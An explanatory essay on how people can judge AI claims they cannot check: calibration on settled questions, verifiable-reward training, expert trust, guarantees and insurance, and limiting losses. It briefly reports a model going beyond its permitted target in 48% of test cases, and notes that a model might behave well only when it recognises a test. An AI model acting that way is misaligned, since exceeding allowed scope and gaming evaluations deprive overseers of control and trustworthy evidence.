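In October 2025 the computer science section of arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review, stopped accepting survey articles that had not already passed peer review. Generative AI had made papers without new results quick and easy to write. The rule reduces the work of arXiv's volunteer moderators but shifts the checking to journals, which are also short of reviewers. It also delays good surveys by people who have not yet found a journal.

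Ma would rather have authors do more of the work. With each paper, they would supply what Ma calls a blueprint, a diagram of the claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions that shows which supports which. The author would do this once, and every reviewer could then examine one link at a time. Ma has built a prototype and doesn't claim that a blueprint proves anything, since the evidence behind a link may still be poor. An author could also have a model draw a convincing blueprint for a bad paper. Blueprints would help most if checking a link took much less time than reading the paper, which hasn't been measured yet.

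### How people decide in practice

Few people calculate the value of a check, but experiments suggest that they respond to the effort it takes and the benefit it brings. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The researchers studied overreliance, which they defined as agreeing with the AI when it was wrong.

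People relied less on wrong AI answers when an explanation made a hard maze easier to check. Simple explanations helped more than complicated ones, which were harder to follow. People also relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more money for being right. The formula for a single claim predicts these results, with the effort of checking as c and the money as the stakes. The results count against the view that people accept wrong answers simply because they trust machines too much.

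Mazes are unusually easy to check, and the participants knew what they would earn. At work, the person who checks often gets nothing extra for catching an error and has to work later to make up the time. The overloaded code reviewers who approved more changes without comment may have made a reasonable choice for themselves, even if their company would have gained from more careful reading.

Even people who respond sensibly to costs can make the wrong choice if they misjudge how often the AI is right. Suppose the exporter's chatbot is right 95% of the time but the exporter believes it is right 99% of the time. The $20 check then seems worth only about $3, so the exporter skips it and gives up an average of $15.25 per shipment.

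## Relying on claims that cannot be checked at a reasonable cost

An exporter who wants to know how often a chatbot gets customs codes right can pay a broker to check a few hundred of them. Company directors would have to wait decades to learn how often it is right about foreign markets, and a reader who asks it why the Thirty Years' War began may never find out whether the answer is right. The directors and the reader can ignore the chatbot's answers or look for some other reason to rely on them. People accept a thermometer's reading or a doctor's or mechanic's diagnosis without checking it, usually for good reasons, and some of those reasons may also apply to AI.

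### Trying the model on settled questions

Scientists often can't check a single reading, so they check the instrument that produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) gives the example of a new spectrometer, a device that splits light into its component colours. A physicist first tries it on hydrogen, whose light contains a well-established pattern of lines. If the pattern appears, the physicist has a reason to trust the spectrometer on an unfamiliar substance. The physicist and historian Allan Franklin counts this procedure, called calibration, among the strategies that give good reasons to believe a result without guaranteeing it. (Forecasters use the same word for how well stated probabilities match the frequency of events.)

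A user can calibrate a model by asking it questions whose answers the user already knows. If it gets 190 out of 200 right, 95% is a fair estimate of how often it will be right on similar questions. Deciding which questions are similar is difficult, a problem the sociologist Harry Collins raised in connection with a dispute in physics.

Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have used large metal bars to detect gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space. Six other experiments found nothing. Physicists needed a good detector to learn whether the waves were there, but they had no confirmed wave to test a detector on, so they couldn't tell whether a detector was good without first knowing whether the waves were there. Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress.

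Weber's critics tried to break the circle by feeding pulses of known energy into their detectors. Their method of analysis picked up the pulses, and Weber's did not. On his university web page, Collins argues that this need not have settled the dispute, because Weber could have replied that an electrical pulse doesn't mimic a gravitational wave. Franklin thinks the physicists judged reasonably, partly because they also knew that Weber had admitted a programming error that created false signals, and that he had reported matching signals in data his two detectors had recorded four hours apart. Collins says he never called the critics irrational. Both positions are compatible with the view that calibration is only as reliable as the argument that the test resembles the real case.

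For a model, settled questions differ from open ones in at least three ways. The model may have seen the answers in training, as models had with some SWE-bench Verified problems. Settled questions also tend to be easier, since people usually settle the easy ones first. A careful user can reduce these two differences, for example by choosing hard questions whose answers have never appeared online. The third difference is that somebody managed to answer the settled questions, and no choice of questions can remove it.

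Weber's critics put test pulses into the same detectors they used to look for gravitational waves. A historian who wants a model to interpret forty unpublished letters could similarly make ten of them letters that a colleague has already studied, without marking which ones. If the model gets the purpose of four of those ten wrong, the historian has good reason to doubt its interpretations of the other thirty.

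Another test doesn't require knowing the right answer. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that people have good reason to trust microscopes partly because they can interfere with a specimen, for example by staining a cell, and see the change they expect. The directors who are thinking of entering India could similarly ask the chatbot to assess the plan again with the profit per item cut from $2 to 20 cents. The company would then have to sell 50 million items a year in a market of 20 million, so if the chatbot still recommends entry, it can't be using the figures properly. If the recommendation changes, the directors have learned only that the figures affect it.

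Calibration also needs a trustworthy answer key. In *Epistemology of Experimental Physics* (2021), the philosopher Nora Mills Boyd accepts that calibration breaks Collins's circle, but notes that physicists learn about their test signals from other instruments, which they calibrated on other signals, and so on. She draws on Hasok Chang's history of the thermometer, in which people started by trusting their sense of hot and cold and accepted instruments partly because the readings largely agreed with it. They then used the instruments to find where their senses were wrong. Answer keys can improve in the same way, as when OpenAI used its models' failures to find faulty tests in coding benchmarks.

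### Does skill at checkable tasks carry over?

Verifier's law makes Collins's objection more serious for models than for spectrometers. Testing a spectrometer on hydrogen doesn't make it better at measuring hydrogen, but developers improve models through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and rewards the right ones. Models therefore get the most practice on questions that are easy to test. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei expects this to produce a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks. He also says virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have agreed answers that are quick to check. If he is right, published scores mostly come from the tasks that suit models best.

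Most tasks that people bring to models come without a program to check the output, according to *Veritas* (2026), which describes a system that writes such programs automatically. On one benchmark, the system's checkers erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions, while the official checkers more often accepted wrong ones.

Training on checkable tasks carries over to similar tasks. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes training the model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 programming tasks. The model's scores on six outside benchmarks rose by between 4.7 and 20 percentage points. On one of them, which involves software projects that take several hours, it went from completing one task in 20 to five in 20, although none of the training tasks were that long. However, all six benchmarks test programming.

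Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models that developers had tuned for reasoning. Most of those that had improved at maths had not improved in other areas. The training method seemed to matter most, so they compared two methods by training one model on maths alone. When it copied worked solutions from a stronger model, its average score on four tests of skills such as conversation and following instructions fell from 45.7 to 29.0 or lower. The average rose to 53.2 when the model earned rewards for right answers.

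Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, found a limit to this effect. They trained a small model on maths problems with verifiable rewards, and its score on one programming test rose from 58.5% to 82.9%, even though the problems included almost no programming. But its score on a set of very hard science questions stayed at 43.4%. In open-ended conversation, a language model acting as judge preferred its answers to a reference model's 29.9% of the time, up from 4.3%. When they instead trained the same small model on conversation, with a reward that imitated human preferences, the judge preferred its answers 61.2% of the time. The conversation results are weak evidence of whether the answers were true, because they measure only the judge's preferences.

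Rewarding only the final answer may also make the reasoning less accurate. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports that such training tends to increase false statements in a model's reasoning, and *KnowRL* (2025) finds that such training fails to keep the reasoning factual. This matters to users who can't check the conclusion and read the reasoning instead. Both papers propose training methods that reduce the problem, and newer models make fewer false statements. The Next Web (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2%.

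Researchers can measure whether a skill carries over to a second task only if they can score that task, so these studies show how well skills carry over from one checkable task to another, but not how well a model does on questions that nobody can settle. For some questions, scoring is a problem even in principle. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) includes a proof that when human judges disagree about answers, no checker that always gives the same verdict on the same answer can be perfectly accurate, because any verdict it gives will contradict some of the judges.

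Calibration works best for claims that belong to a large group, such as customs codes or transcriptions of old letters, in which a typical claim could be checked at some expense. It helps little with an explanation of the Thirty Years' War, because the user has no settled explanations of similar wars to test the model on.

### Trusting a model as people trust experts

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that relying on an expert is often more reasonable than thinking a question through for oneself. One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. A reader who believes the paper doesn't have the evidence for it but can have good reasons to think that the authors do. Hardwig later stressed that this trust depends on the expert's character. The expert must be truthful, competent, careful and aware of the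 limits of their own knowledge.

Tests can show that a model is competent, at least on questions with answers. It is harder to tell whether a model can be truthful or careful in the human sense, but developers can test how it behaves when honesty would keep it from finishing a task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of models on difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the target it had permission to work on in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

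OpenAI cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It also tells readers to weigh the results alongside its findings on whether the model can tell that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in 2001 how a novice can choose between experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence the novice could use, but they are less informative about an AI model than about a person.

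| Evidence | From a human expert | From a model |
|---|---|---|
| How well they argue and answer objections | Some sign of competence | Very little, because a model can argue fluently for either side |
| Whether other experts agree | Strong if they reached their views separately | Weak if the other models learned from similar text |
| Credentials and the opinion of people in the field | Exams, licences, reputation | Test scores and outside evaluations, which apply to one version |
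| Interests and biases | Often visible, such as a fee | The developer's interests are visible, but the effects of training are not |
| Track record | Useful when outcomes become public | Useful when outcomes become public |

Goldman thought that a track record might be the novice's best evidence, since people who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day. But many kinds of claims produce too few clear outcomes to judge a track record, as calculated in the section on forecasts.

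Someone else can sometimes compile the track record for a novice. GPQA is a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists. Skilled people from other fields mostly failed to answer them, even with web access. Vellum, a software vendor, lists OpenAI's figure of 96.0% for GPT-6 Astra on the hardest subset, GPQA Diamond. A novice who disagrees with Astra on a question like these should therefore usually defer to it, despite being unable to check the answer or tell which one in 25 is wrong.

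Astra's 96% score is a good reason to rely on it for textbook knowledge that is hard to look up, but a weaker reason to rely on it for new research. The questions have agreed answers and offer four options, while a chemist in the middle of a project may be asking something that no specialist has settled. The questions have also been public for years, so some of them may have been in Astra's training data.

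*Do We See Through a Social Microscope?* (Allchin, 1999) compares a scientist's credibility to the image in a microscope. People study the image instead of the specimen, and they consider a scientist's credibility instead of checking each report. Credibility is informative partly because a scientist who publishes a false result carries the damage to the next job. But a company can replace an AI model that has a poor record, which leaves users with little evidence for judging the new one.

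### Making somebody pay for mistakes

In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the idea of a credence good, a product or service whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using it. One of their examples is appendix removal, because the patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the appendix was diseased. Much AI output is a credence good. The directors who follow a chatbot's advice on India see what happened to their profits but not whether the advice was good.

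A guarantee of accuracy can help a buyer choose between sellers, but it helps less when the claims are harder to check. Suppose one company's model gives wrong answers 5% of the time and another's 20%, and each company considers paying customers $1,000 for every error. If customers discover all the errors, the guarantee costs the first company an average of $50 per answer and the second $200, so the second may not be able to afford it. If customers discover only one error in a hundred, the costs fall to 50 cents and $2, and both companies can offer the guarantee.

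A seller can instead cover a loss that everyone can see, so nobody has to decide whether the claim was true. For example, a company could promise to pay the exporter's $1,000 in fines and delays whenever the chatbot's customs code is wrong. If the chatbot is right 95% of the time, this costs the company $50 per shipment on average. If the exporter pays $50 for the promise, the average gain is $45, the same as from using the codes unchecked. The exporter faces no risk from wrong codes, and the company has a reason to look for cheaper ways of catching errors. The same arrangement would work badly for medical advice. A company that insured a patient against strokes would pay for many strokes that good advice couldn't have prevented, and would have to charge for them.

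Insurers also have to worry about many customers being wrong at once. If 1,000 exporters each have an independent 5% chance of a $1,000 loss, the total averages $50,000 and rarely exceeds about $70,000. If they all ask the same model the same question, they will tend to get the same code, and the insurer could face a $1 million loss the one time in 20 that the code is wrong.

Catalini and colleagues expect companies to make money by accepting responsibility for what AI systems do, which they call "liability-as-a-service". They want governments to require standard incident reports and records that outsiders can audit, so that insurers can price the risk. In the Social Europe article, Frey also lists insurance, audit trails and clear standards of due diligence among the things businesses need before AI agents move money or file paperwork. These measures suit claims that cause a visible loss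 when they are wrong, such as a fine or a failed payment, but insurers would not cover errors in a claim about why a war began.

### When firms stop checking

Catalini and colleagues also argue that, if nothing changes, firms will increasingly use AI output without checking it. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates, while the cost of checking the result falls more slowly. The range of tasks AI can do cheaply therefore grows faster than the range people can afford to check, and checking capacity limits how much value people get from AI.

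The danger lies in tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Suppose an AI-written report is worth $100 to a firm if it is right, and a perfect check costs $60. One report in ten is wrong, and each wrong one costs the firm $100 and its customers $600. The firm earns an average of $80 per report if it checks none of them and $30 if it checks them all. If it had to cover its customers' losses, it would earn only $20 per unchecked report, so checking would be better. A firm that checks anyway may also lose business to competitors that don't. Catalini and colleagues call the harm a "Trojan Horse" externality, because the output meets every measured target but doesn't do what people wanted.

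They think the supply of human checkers may also shrink, both because junior jobs are being lost and because of a "codifier's curse", in which experts create the data that trains their replacements by writing down what they know. They cite research that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI. The fall was concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to replace work, while employment held steady or grew in jobs where AI assists people's judgment.

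Computers can do the checking for some tasks, although the argument assumes that people have to. For example, a computer program checked the 17 million lines of the Riemann hypothesis proof in about three minutes. When there is a precise specification, cheaper computing makes checking cheaper too. Catalini and colleagues' warning about shared blind spots is a good objection to having a second chatbot check the work, but a weak one to using Lean or a test suite, because their results don't depend on what the chatbot learned.

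They disagree on this point with the economist Pascual Restrepo. In his model, AI eventually takes over every task that growth depends on, and output then rises with the amount of computing. Much of the disagreement is about whether checking is one of those tasks. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) offers some support for Catalini's side. In its model, if a job contains anything new, the human effort it takes grows in proportion to its size. Making the results easier to check reduces that effort but doesn't stop it from growing. This result is also theoretical, and it depends on how much of the work is new.

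Frey's article compares two experiments whose results fit the argument. In one, an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer support workers by about 14%, and their work was standardised and easy to evaluate. In the other, Becker's trial, AI slowed down experienced programmers working on large projects. But the two groups differed in many ways besides how easily they could check the output, and AI programming tools have improved since the trial.

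The harm would be smaller if firms had to pay for more of it. Catalini and colleagues name three other ways to reduce it: tools that summarise an agent's actions so an expert can read them quickly, simulated practice that trains new experts, and AI systems that default to cautious behaviour when supervision lapses. Nothing in their model implies that people should stop using AI where checks are cheap.

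### Limiting the damage

A user who can't find out how often a model is right can still reduce the cost of its mistakes. If the retailer gains $100 from each correct code and loses $1,000 from each wrong one, it could use unchecked codes only if fewer than about 9% were wrong. If a user can limit the loss to $200, for example by capping what an AI agent may spend, the model can be wrong up to a third of the time and still be worth using. With a loss of $50, it can be wrong up to two-thirds of the time, so the user needs only a rough idea of how often it is right.

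Relying on an unchecked claim works if people notice any mistake in time to undo it. A programmer can withdraw a faulty update in minutes, but can't take back customer records that leaked while it was running. A wrong date in a history book is easy to correct once a reader notices it, but by then other authors may have copied it.

Another approach is to use the model for ideas and check them by other means. Google's AlphaEvolve, which Wei describes as a clever form of guess-and-check, generates many candidate solutions to a problem, such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven smaller ones. A program then scores each candidate and discards the bad ones, so they do little harm. Similarly, a historian can ask a model for ten possible reasons why a merchant hid a letter, then look in the archive for evidence of the two that seem promising. If the other eight are nonsense, reading them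 takes only a few minutes.

Using a model for ideas has its own risk, because a suggestion can be hard to forget. Physicians who saw faulty recommendations did worse than those who saw sound ones, even though they were free to ignore the advice. Writing down one's own view before asking may help. A model's list of possible explanations may also omit the right one, and a long list can make a search seem more complete than it is.

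Sometimes it is best not to use a claim at all, especially when a mistake would do serious, permanent harm and the only reason to believe the claim is that it is fluently written. But ignoring a claim can also do harm, depending on the alternative. Someone far from any doctor who asks a chatbot about chest pain may have nothing else to go on. The same chatbot can be reliable enough to follow when it says to go to hospital, but not when it says to stay at home. Suppose a trip to hospital costs $100 and staying at home with a heart attack is as bad as losing $1 million. If the chatbot says to go, the trip is worthwhile even if the chance of a heart attack is only one in 5,000. If it says to stay at home, that advice is worth following only if the remaining chance of a heart attack is less than about one in 10,000.

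### Matching the grounds to the claim

The table suggests the best available reason for relying on six kinds of claim when the user can't check them directly.

| Claim | Best reason to rely on it | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| The customs code for an ordinary product | Calibration on codes that a broker has confirmed | A new model or an unusual product |
| The answer to an advanced science question | Scores on similar questions that specialists have settled | Questions at the edge of research |
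| The figures in a tax return | A seller who promises to pay any penalty | Exclusions in the contract |
| This patient should take a blood thinner | Published trials, and a doctor who knows her history and answers for the decision | A doctor with no time to look |
| Entering the Indian market will double profits | None is strong, so test it in one city | Conditions that change when the company expands |
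| Religion was the main cause of the Thirty Years' War | None, so treat it as an idea to explore | An argument that sounds settled |
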